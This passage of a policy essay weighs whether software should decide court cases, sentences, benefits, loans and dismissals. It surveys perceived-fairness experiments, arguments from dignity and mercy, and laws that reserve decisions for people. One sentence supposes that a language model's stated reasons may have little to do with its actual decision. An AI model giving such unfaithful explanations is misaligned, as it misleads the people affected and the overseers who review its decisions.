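Wu draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's decades of research into why people accept court decisions to argue that they accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they feel that a court has heard and respected them. For this to be an argument against machines, people must also feel that only another person can hear them, which researchers can test.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans to rate the fairness of a decision procedure from 1 to 7. Each participant read about a man who was denied a refund for a 2,500-dollar camera, was denied bail on a drugs charge, or was sentenced to the maximum fifteen years for manslaughter after a teller had a fatal heart attack during his bank robbery. Either a person or an algorithm made the decision, and the story always described the decision-maker as highly competent. The stories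 also varied in whether the man got a hearing and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on rating, first experiment | Effect on rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

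In the second experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning helped the algorithm about as much as they helped the person. An algorithm with both would therefore score almost exactly the same as a person with neither:

0.287 + 0.295 − 0.578 = 0.004

The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting". It compares a good machine procedure with a poor human one, but a person who followed the good procedure would still be more than half a point ahead. Offsetting could matter for a small refund claim, where John might otherwise get no hearing. It matters much less for a murder trial, where the defendant already gets one.

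In an exploratory analysis, the gap depended more on how accurate and thorough participants thought the decision-maker was than on whether they thought it had given John a voice or understood his position. A lack of human understanding therefore did not seem to be their main objection, and published evidence that a machine was more accurate might narrow the gap. But participants had already read that the algorithm was very accurate, and many apparently discounted that claim.

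If Wu is right about stakes, the gap should widen as the decision becomes graver. The estimated gap did grow, from 0.35 points for the refund to 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. None of the stories involved the death penalty.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, studied the effect of giving reasons rather than hearings. Their 4,250 participants in Germany read about an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother seeking a bilingual daycare place and a student applying for a master's degree. Some participants saw no reasons for the decision, or only a statement that it followed the applicable regulations. Others saw reasons that applied the criteria to the particular person, or that explained what would have changed the decision. These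 individual reasons raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, which largely closed the gap between them and in some cases removed it.

This is useful to an agency whether or not the reasons it gives are honest. The experiment provides no evidence that readers would notice if a language model's stated reasons had little to do with its decision.

Participants in both studies read about a stranger, whereas Tyler's claim concerns people with a case of their own. A defendant facing fifteen years in prison may not react like somebody answering an online survey. The argument also has a moral version, which doesn't depend on how anyone feels. Chen and colleagues quote the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that law should treat people as having a view of their own about how a norm applies to them. A sham hearing could satisfy a defendant without treating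 them this way. Waldron's version requires a decision-maker that can change its decision for a good reason. Suttle and Lillis found that language models do change their decisions when an advocate argues better, but people disagree about whether this amounts to considering somebody's view.

### Dignity and responsibility

The argument from dignity is best known from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a ban say a machine can't appreciate the value of a human life, so letting it choose whom to kill treats the victim as an object. The same argument could apply to a machine that chose whom to execute. Cox quotes the technology scholar Meg Leta Jones, who wrote that treating somebody "in a wholly computational manner" reduces their dignity.

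In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey accepted that autonomous weapons can offend human dignity in several ways, but pointed out that other weapons do so too and that "dignity" has several meanings. She advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

Courts have the same problem without software. A judge who spends four minutes on a guilty plea hardly treats the defendant as an individual. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences partly because they treated convicted people as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass", although people wrote and applied the law. The insult in these cases comes from ignoring the individual. Anyone defending the strong claim would have to show that it is insulting for a machine to decide a person's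 case even when it takes account of everything about him. Some people find that obvious and others don't, and it is unclear what would persuade either side.

In *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026), the political scientist Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries, argues that jurors should feel the gravity of a verdict because it may inflict pain on an innocent person. They should imagine themselves in the defendant's place, struggle with their doubts and be willing to answer for the punishment. She says that an AI system accounts only for the amount of uncertainty, while jurors must consider what kind it is. For example, a juror who is only 95% sure because an important witness hasn't testified should ask for more evidence, while a juror who is 95% sure after hearing everyone has to decide.

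Software can also flag missing evidence, so this distinction is probably not the strongest part of her case. Her argument from responsibility is stronger, because no program suffers if it sends the wrong person to prison. But the history she cites partly weakens that argument. The legal historian James Whitman traced the reasonable doubt standard to Christian jurors who were afraid to judge at all. He suggested that requiring a unanimous verdict comforts jurors because they can take the responsibility and "diffuse it among themselves". American jurors may feel the weight of a decision, but they hardly answer for it, since they normally give no reasons and face no penalty for an honest mistake. An official who had approved the use of a machine would be easier to hold to account, though after many verdicts that official would probably feel little of the weight of each one.

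In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expected objections based on machine error to weaken as technology improved, so they appealed to democratic equality instead. They argued that people who judge others should be open to judgment in the same way, and that a juror should be able to think that she could have been the defendant. They suggested that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) cites them among the scholars who share an intuition against AI judges.

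This helps explain why many countries have ordinary citizens decide guilt when trained experts might do it better. The argument's weakness is that the roles are often reversible only in theory. A federal judge with a salary for life is very unlikely to end up in the position of Leah, the imaginary bank robber. Legislators who adopted a machine to decide cases would also be subject to it if the police ever charged them, which would give them some reason to make it fair. But if the machine decided Leah's case, nobody judging her would be thinking that they could have been in her place.

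### Mercy

According to Wu, Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman worry that AI systems will promote "codified justice at the expense of equitable justice". Codified justice applies the same rules in the same way to everybody, while equitable justice adjusts the result to the particular case.

Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* describes the quality at risk as conscience, the ability to see that a mechanically correct outcome is unacceptable and say, "I cannot do this." This goes further than sparing an ambulance a fine, which the rule's makers would have wanted. A merciful judge may decline to impose a sentence even while thinking that the law fits the case, that its makers intended the sentence and that the defendant deserves it.

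The evidence that software can't do this is mixed. GPT-4o set sympathy aside in the war crimes appeal, but some of the open models in JusticeAxis were too flexible. A deeper difficulty is that mercy becomes a rule when a program applies it. If software shortened the sentence of everyone who had grown up in a violent home, defendants with that history would come to expect the reduction as a right. It might be a good rule, but most people wouldn't call it mercy, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

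But people dispense mercy unevenly. Virginia's judges were more lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high risk scores. A judge's capacity for mercy is little comfort to a black defendant who doesn't receive it. Anyone who defends human mercy has to accept some of this inequality or find a way to limit it, usually by writing rules.

### Judging by results

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, rejects the strong claim that a person should decide even when software is more accurate. He thinks courts should assess a judge by the output, whatever process produced it. He proposes a "Modified John Henry Test", named after the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average performers do the same tasks, and experts rate the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at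 least as well as the average person. It should be compared with the people it would replace, so a program considered for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appeal judges.

Volokh would have experts judge opinions on questions of law by how persuasive they are, but he would test findings of fact differently. If a program assisting judges kept drafting opinions that they adopted, he would eventually let it decide cases itself. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said it was hard to see why anyone should "prefer judges who are proven to produce a worse work product".

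Persuasion is a doubtful measure when a life is at stake, because a well-written opinion can defend the wrong punishment. Average accuracy also doesn't show how mistakes are distributed. A single program might wrongly convict nearly every defendant of a certain kind, whereas a thousand juries make different mistakes. Volokh's main practical worry is that somebody might hack an AI judge or exploit a glitch in it. Unlike bribing a juror, which corrupts one trial, hacking the program could corrupt all of them.

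The law professor Aziz Huq concluded that people have no general right to a human decision. As The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains, he accepts that automation has flaws but thinks the remedy should be "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". He sees no reason to prefer human errors to machine errors unless the machine errors are harder to correct. He concedes that machines may perform worse than people at some decisions.

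Huq would give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A program is calibrated if, for example, 92% of the defendants to whom it gives a 92% chance of guilt are guilty. In *Mercy*, a 2026 film that Chakravarti discusses, an AI court will execute a police officer unless he can bring his "guilt score" down from 97.5% to 92%. Even if that machine were perfectly calibrated, about eight in every hundred defendants who scored just above the cutoff would be innocent. A calibrated score expresses the risk of error as a number, which juries never do, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable for an execution.

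Human review can also add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical case in which most appeals against students' grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. If officials wrongly raise those marks, the grades become less accurate. The article recommends reviewing how well the whole system performs. In *Robophobia*, Woods treats the preference for people as a bias and argues that people routinely choose humans over better-performing machines in courts, hospitals and elsewhere.

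Cox replies that arguments for a "better decision" assume that somebody knows what better means. This objection is weak when the question is guilt, because convicting fewer innocent people without acquitting more guilty ones is an improvement under almost any view of justice. It is much stronger when the question is whether a murderer should die or spend his life in prison, because people who agree on all the facts still disagree about that. Volokh and Huq therefore have a strong case for letting software help decide guilt and a much weaker one for letting it choose the punishment.

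### Twenty more wrongful convictions

Suppose 1,000 people stand trial. Human juries would wrongly convict 30 and software would wrongly convict 10, and both would acquit the same number of guilty people. Insisting on human juries would then mean 20 more wrongful convictions. These figures are invented, but the one for juries is plausible. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent.

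The danger to an innocent defendant is much greater than 30 in 1,000, because most defendants are probably guilty. If 200 of the 1,000 are innocent, the risks are:

Human jury: 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

Software: 10 ÷ 200 = 5%

An innocent woman who insisted on a human jury would triple her risk of conviction. It is hard to argue that this would protect her dignity, since wrongful imprisonment would injure it far more than being judged by software. If she were convicted, a respectful hearing would not have given her the acquittal she mainly wanted. Role reversal may even count against the jury, because a juror who imagined herself innocent and on trial would want the more accurate decision-maker.

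Chakravarti's argument holds up better. Somebody could believe that a community should take responsibility for its own verdicts, even if that means 20 more wrongful convictions. But the 20 people convicted would be entitled to ask why. High stakes are a reason to want a person to decide, but they are also a reason to want fewer mistakes. Almost any principle could justify 20 wrongful parking fines, but it would take an extremely good one to justify 20 wrongful executions.

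A court could let defendants choose between a human jury and software, as American defendants can often give up a jury and have a judge decide alone. But most innocent defendants would presumably choose the software, so asking for a jury would start to look like a sign of guilt, and other defendants would then avoid it too. The choice would also satisfy only some critics, because if the community owes it to itself to judge its own members, a defendant can't waive that duty on its behalf.

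The best reply to a figure showing that software convicts fewer innocent people may be that nobody could establish it. Courts rarely learn for certain who was innocent. Researchers could stage incidents so that they knew the truth, then give the evidence to juries and to software. But a staged theft has no frightened witnesses or detectives under pressure to close the case, so the results might not carry over to murder trials. The software might also convict fewer innocent people only because it acquitted more guilty ones. If it acquitted 20 more innocent defendants and 100 more guilty ones, five guilty people would go free for each innocent person spared. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer, so he would have accepted that trade, but many voters wouldn't.

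These doubts are about accuracy, so they support only the weaker claim. They may still last a long time, because there is no obvious way to establish which verdicts in real trials were correct.

### A human veto on punishment

One compromise is to let software decide guilt but require a person to approve the punishment. The person could reduce or refuse a sentence but could not increase it or convict somebody whom the software had cleared. Similarly, American governors who can commute death sentences cannot impose them.

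In the example, such a veto could not raise the number of innocent people punished above 10, and might lower it. Some guilty people would escape punishment, but anyone who wants mercy has already accepted that. The veto would therefore keep the gain in accuracy while allowing mercy, and a named person would be responsible for every punishment that went ahead.

It would satisfy Chakravarti only in part, because she wants jurors to struggle with the evidence as well as the sentence. An arrangement closer to her view would require a human jury and the software to agree before anyone was convicted. If their mistakes were independent, the number of innocent people convicted would fall to between one and two:

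200 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 1.5

The cost would fall on the other side. Suppose the jury and the software each fail to convict 10% of the 800 guilty defendants. Either alone would acquit 80 of them, while requiring agreement would acquit:

800 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 152

The jury and the software would often believe the same lying witness, so the real benefit to innocent defendants would be smaller, as would the number of extra acquittals. But in the calculation, the 20 extra wrongful convictions come from relying on people alone. Someone who thinks that only people should condemn a person can keep the jury and still let the software block a conviction. Someone who wants to remove the jury altogether would have to argue that it costs too much or frees too many guilty people. Those arguments are respectable, but weaker than the objection that innocent people are sent to prison.

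A veto has other weaknesses. A judge whose career would suffer if a released offender committed another crime might be least willing to use the veto in the cases that attract the most attention. Judges might also use it more for some groups than for others. An agency could at least publish how often each judge used the veto and for whom.

The public would probably accept this arrangement, perhaps too easily. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested a procedure in which a person considers an algorithm's recommendation and then makes the final decision. Across two experiments with 7,651 participants in total, this removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the person barely reviewed the case. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. The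 researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

Re and Solow-Niederman had thought that keeping a person in the system might preserve its legitimacy, but only by sacrificing efficiency and uniformity. The 2026 result raises the more troubling possibility that a court could keep its legitimacy with very little effort, by having someone glance at each file, which makes public approval poor evidence that the person would actually overrule the software.

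### From the death penalty to a parking fine

Wu contrasts the death sentence with the automated speeding ticket, and legislators who reserve some decisions for people have to draw a line somewhere between the two. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that anyone judging whether a rule derived from data treats a person acceptably should consider how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. For the choice between a person and a machine, it also seems to matter whether anyone can undo a mistake and whether the decision condemns the person it affects.

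| Decision | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Does it condemn the person? | A reasonable role for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death sentence | No | Yes | Share in the verdict and decide the punishment |
| Prison | Partly. A court can release and compensate the prisoner but can't return the years | Yes | Share in the verdict and decide the punishment |
| Loss of benefits | Often, if the money arrives soon enough | Not unless the agency alleges fraud | Check a disputed case before payments stop |
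| Parking fine | Usually, with a refund | Barely | Hear appeals and claims of hardship |

Death and prison differ in degree more than in kind. An executed person can never be released, which is a strong argument against capital punishment however the court decides guilt. But ten years in prison can't be given back either, and a prison sentence expresses blame too. The arguments about mercy and responsibility therefore apply to both, and a rule requiring a human decision only in capital cases would leave out nearly everyone who faces serious punishment.

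Stopping someone's benefits can do more damage than a short prison sentence, but it isn't meant as a punishment. Nobody has to decide how much blame the claimant deserves, so the arguments about moral weight and mercy apply less strongly. The claimant mainly needs a correct decision quickly. If software is correct more often, that is a good reason to use it, as long as a person reviews disputed cases before the money stops. A family that waits two months for a correction may already have lost a home that back payments won't recover.

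For a parking fine, most drivers would probably settle for a correct ticket and a refund process that works. Henning and Langenbach cite earlier research in which people preferred automated decisions for traffic control. But the type of decision is only a rough guide to the stakes. A 100-dollar fine that merely irritates one driver could take another's food money for the week, and in some places a driver can lose the licence he needs for work over an unpaid fine. A fixed list of grave decisions would overlook these drivers, so a city also needs to let drivers reach a person by showing hardship.

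Small errors can also add up to a lot of money. If a country's cameras automatically issued ten million fines a year and 1% were wrong, 100,000 people would pay for something they had not done. Testing the cameras and refunding everyone affected by a faulty one would be cheaper than having a person read ten million tickets, and would probably catch more of the mistakes.

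## Which decisions does the law reserve for people?

Few legislators have tried to list the decisions that are too grave for software. Most laws on automated decisions apply when a decision seriously affects a person, such as by denying her a job or a loan, and specify how much another person must contribute to it. Legislators and courts have used four main techniques.

Suppose a bank's program recommends refusing a woman's loan application. Under a ban on decisions made solely by software, somebody at the bank must consider the application before the bank refuses it. A duty of human oversight may protect her less, because a trained employee must be able to monitor and override the program but might never open her file. If she has only a right to human review, the program can refuse her immediately, and a person looks at the case if she complains. The fourth technique reserves court decisions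 for judges, so if the bank later sued her over another debt, a judge would have to decide the claim, although software could usually help with the research.

A right to human review probably costs a company least, because many people never use it. If a program wrongly refused 500 applicants and 5% of them complained, a person would see 25 of the 500 mistakes. A ban on solely automated decisions covers all 500, but it helps them only if an employee examines each case instead of just approving the program's decision.

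### Article 22 and its exceptions

The best-known ban is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefits has a legal effect. Refusing someone a loan can affect them just as badly, though it may have no legal effect because nobody is entitled to a loan.

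Although Article 22 describes a right, Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that it works as a prohibition. A bank that breaks it has acted unlawfully even if the woman never objects.

GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists the law's three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An online lender that promises an answer within a minute might rely on the first exception, and a tax office that automatically fines people for late returns would need the second. Consent must be freely given, so a bank that turned away everyone who refused would have trouble relying on the third.

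A company that uses the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. A statute that authorises the decision must contain its own suitable safeguards. Article 22 therefore combines two of the techniques. It starts as a ban, but the person often has a right to review when an exception applies.

The word "solely" could have made the ban easy to avoid. But European regulators said in their guidance on the article that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their contribution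 little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

### Scores that another company relies on

A company might also try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work, so that one business calculates a score and another makes the decision. Germany's largest credit agency, SCHUFA, sells scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had given her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA told her the result and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

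The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on that score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The court's main reason, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was the risk of a gap in protection if the score counted only as preparation. The bank could then point to the employee who signed the refusal, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and OQ would have no one to ask about the calculation. The court also noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

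The ruling makes it hard for SCHUFA to rely on the contract exception. That exception requires a contract between the person and the company responsible for the decision, and a credit agency usually has no contract with the people it scores. Without one, it needs their explicit consent or a national law that permits the scoring. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court of Justice sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permitted the scoring.

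The legal status of a score also depends on what the credit agency's customers do with it. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another reads their bank statements and refuses 60. SCHUFA very probably made an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but may not have made one about the second bank's, even though it ran the same calculation for both. The court did not set a percentage, and a credit agency can't easily see how its customers decide.

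In 2025 the court added a duty to explain. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles used on her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Eric Loomis had no comparable right in Wisconsin, where he could not inspect the formula behind his COMPAS score.

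These rulings don't directly govern sentencing in Europe, because a separate EU directive covers the police and the criminal courts. That directive similarly bans harmful decisions made solely by software, unless national law allows them and guarantees at least the right to have a person intervene.

### Britain starts from permission

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote this part of it. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK, while Article 22 remains in force in the EU.

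The new British section, *Automated individual decision-making*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Parliament wrote into the statute a requirement that EU regulators had set out only in guidance. It also made solely automated decisions generally allowed, so a British bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions before its software refuses a loan. The bank must tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond, and give her a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as medical records.

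The change makes little difference to many borrowers, because a European lender could often have used the contract exception and given them the same right to review. People lose most where no exception would have applied. In Europe a person would have had to consider such a case before the decision, but in Britain a person considers it only if somebody asks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction, which would let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

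### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates systems rather than individual decisions. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include helping judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular set of facts. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

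Article 14 gives a person the power to intervene but does not generally require anyone to check each result. An exception is identifying people by their faces or other biometric data, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The AI Act's clearest statement about judges is in recital 61, part of its introductory text, which states that AI may support judges but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. A European government that wanted to appoint a program as a judge would probably face bigger obstacles in its constitution and the right to a fair trial than in the AI Act.

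The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, unless they profile people. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice refused to let a company avoid Article 22 by describing its credit score as preparation. A program that finds precedents for a judge is less worrying than a credit score, but the choice and order of the precedents can influence the ruling, so courts may have to decide which tasks count as preparatory.

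None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had taken effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European court that uses a research program must follow data protection law and its own procedural rules, but it has no right to demand the design features in Article 14.

### Firing by software in California

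California's new employment law specifies in more detail what the person has to do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

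Suppose a delivery company's software reports that a driver is always late and recommends firing her. To corroborate the recommendation, a manager could compare it with her personnel file or interview her colleagues. The law also lets him use the same data that produced the recommendation. If faulty location records made her look late, rereading them might not reveal the fault.

The company must tell the driver in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result. She can also ask for a meaningful description of her data that the system used. In some legal proceedings, once she has shown that the company used such a system to discipline her, the company must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That is sensible because the company, unlike the driver, knows how it made the decision.

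The meaning of "primarily" will matter a great deal, but National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law does not define it. An employer that gave the software's score 40% of the weight and a manager's opinion 60% would presumably avoid the restriction, even if the manager saw the score before forming that opinion.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), that bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, and would have protected independent contractors. The new law protects only employees, so a Californian who drives for an app as a contractor can't use it to bring the kind of challenge that the drivers won in Amsterdam. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that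 another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

### Only a judge may judge

Virginia's legislature applied the fourth technique to nearly all of criminal justice. Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) covers decisions on detention before trial, prosecution, verdicts, sentencing, probation, parole and rehabilitation. The judge or other official responsible must make each decision, and none may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The definition of an AI tool includes any algorithm that analyses data and generates predictions, so it may even cover the paper scoresheet that Virginia has used since 2002.

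An apparent earlier draft from the Virginia General Assembly would have barred decisions made "solely on the basis of" a tool's recommendation. The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) reports that Governor Glenn Youngkin sent the bill back with a recommendation about human oversight. A judge who signs whatever the software proposes would have broken the draft's rule, whereas under the enacted text he can say that he was involved. A defendant could reply that signing a decision is not the same as making it, but the law gives him no new way to raise the point and only preserves the objections that other law already allows.

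France has had a stricter rule since 1978. If a court decision involves assessing someone's behaviour, the court may not base it on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. This avoids arguments about how much a judge relied on a profile.

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would go further by banning courts from using AI to score a person's risk for any purpose, including bail, reoffending and the credibility of witnesses. No authority could relax the ban. Courts could still use AI output on sentencing as advice if a judge evaluated it independently. The Supreme Court published the draft in June 2026 and accepted comments until 15 July.

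India could therefore adopt something like Malaysia's sentencing tool, if its recommendations could be explained, but not a forecasting tool like COMPAS. The distinction is defensible, since sentencing by forecast punishes someone for what he might do, while comparison with past sentences concerns what he has done. In practice the two overlap, because judges may have given longer terms to people they considered dangerous, and a program that learned from those sentences would repeat that judgment without showing a risk score. The draft also defines AI as machine-based, so it might not stop a clerk from calculating a risk score on paper.

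The draft otherwise presumes in favour of responsible adoption, and a court that refuses to allow a system must record its reasons. Officials must normally verify AI output, but the responsible official may waive this by recording reasons in writing. Officials who use AI remain accountable for their decisions and can't blame an invented precedent or an opaque system for a plainly wrong decision. Forbes India's *India's AI court regulations put judicial accountability first* defends this combination, arguing that a court can't make much use of its tools until the public trusts them.

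The 2022 opinion of China's Supreme People's Court bars AI from replacing judges, however advanced the technology becomes. It also gives judges and other users the right to decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time, which seems to conflict with the reported duty to consult the system on every case.

International bodies have issued voluntary guidelines on how courts use AI. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) describes fifteen principles that the UN agency planned to launch on 4 December 2025. Rath (2025) reports that the principles advise judges not to delegate their mandate to AI. That same week, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025).

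| Instrument | Decision covered | What it reserves for a person | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | A real part in the decision, with exceptions for contract, law and consent | Yes, since 2018 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 and Annex III | High-risk uses, including help for judges | The power to ignore, reverse or stop the system | The Act is, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 |
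| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Intervention on request, with stricter rules for sensitive data | Yes, since February 2026 |
| Virginia: section 19.2-11.14 | Criminal justice, from bail to parole | The decision itself | Yes, since 1 July 2025 |
| California: SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroboration of the software's output | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
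| France: data protection law of 1978 | Court decisions that assess behaviour | The assessment of personality | Yes |
| China: Supreme People's Court opinion | Court judgments | The decision and responsibility for it | Yes, as court policy since December 2022 |
| India: draft court regulations | Court decisions | The decision, with a complete ban on AI risk scores | No, still a draft |
| UNESCO guidelines | Court decisions | The judge's mandate | Published, but not binding |

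### When both sides choose a machine

Arbitration could offer a way around these rules, because the parties to a private dispute can agree on who will decide it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, if both parties agree to use it. The program analyses the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. Forbes India is therefore right that arbitral institutions still refuse to let a machine make the decision, but in a simple case the human arbitrator may have little to add to the draft.

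Two companies that wanted a program alone to decide their dispute would run into legal difficulties. French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person. Many other arbitration laws leave the question open, so the losing side could ask a court to refuse to enforce the award. The companies could instead sign a contract that bound them to accept the program's answer, as businesses sometimes agree to accept a surveyor's valuation. The winner could then sue for breach of contract but could not rely on the treaty that makes arbitration awards enforceable in most countries. The EU's AI Act also lists similar uses of AI in arbitration as high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

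People who choose a human arbitrator may expect that person to decide their case. In 2025 a consumer who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had handed his work to a chatbot. If a program chose the winner, the parties did not get the decision-maker they had agreed on, though using software to check grammar would hardly matter.

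Consent is a good reason to let a machine decide when the parties are two building firms with lawyers, but a much weaker one when a customer has accepted an arbitration clause by clicking through a phone company's terms. California's employment law deals with unequal bargaining power by letting a union, but not an individual worker, give up the law's protection. The union's agreement must explicitly waive the law and provide its own protection from algorithmic management. Virginia's criminal law has no exception for consent, so a defendant could not choose a program over the local judge, even if he believed it would treat him more fairly.

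## How are hard cases passed to people, and do people then decide better?

A law can require that a person take part in a decision, but someone still has to choose which cases reach that person and when. Wu called this boundary between machine and human the "linchpin" of a hybrid system. Designers have four main ways to set it, and each misses some hard cases.

### Four routes to a person

Software can pass a case to a person when its confidence is low, which engineers call deferral. A platform might let its classifier remove any post that scores above 0.95 for "threat", leave up any post below 0.30, and send the rest to a reviewer. This method is inexpensive, but it works only if the software's confidence is low in the hard cases.

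A legislature or company can instead write a fixed list of grave decisions, such as prison sentences, that always go to a person, whatever the software's confidence. But the list is itself a rule, so it sends people thousands of routine cases and still misses some grave ones, such as an unpaid fine that leads to a driver losing his licence.

The person affected can also appeal, and often has information the software lacked, for instance that her angry post was about an orange shed. But many people never appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour. A successful appeal may also correct one case without fixing the cause, as happened at first with the Colombian police cartoon.

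Wu suggests certiorari, the procedure the U.S. Supreme Court uses to choose its cases. The losing side petitions the Court, which hears the case if four of the nine justices agree. The Court receives thousands of petitions a year, hears several dozen cases and usually gives no reasons for refusing the others. Wu leaves open whether people, software or a mixture should choose the cases.

The US Supreme Court looks mainly for important questions on which lower courts have disagreed, and seldom takes a case only because the court below made a mistake. This suits a body that settles what a rule means for everyone, as the Oversight Board does for Meta, but it does little for a woman whose bank refused her a loan because of an ordinary error in her file. The Court can be this selective because most people who lose a trial already have a right to one appeal. A platform that copied the Court's selective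 review without that earlier right to appeal would leave most mistakes uncorrected.

| Route | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Ambiguous words and unfamiliar facts, if the software detects them | Confident mistakes, absurd results and grave cases that look clear |
| Fixed list | Grave decisions of a known type | Unusual hardship in an ordinary type of case |
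| Appeal | Missing context and absurd results | Mistakes that nobody reports |
| Selection by a body | Unclear rules and conflicting values | Ordinary errors |

An agency can combine these routes, but it still needs audits like those the Oversight Board requested from Meta to find the cases that every route misses.

### The deferral rule

If software defers when its confidence is low, somebody has to set the cut-off. Let p be the chance that the software is right about a case, C the cost of an error, h the cost of a human review and e the chance that the reviewer gets it wrong. The expected cost is (1 − p)C if the software decides and h + eC if a person does. The software should therefore defer when:

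(1 − p)C > h + eC

Dividing by C and rearranging gives the cut-off:

p < 1 − e − h ÷ C

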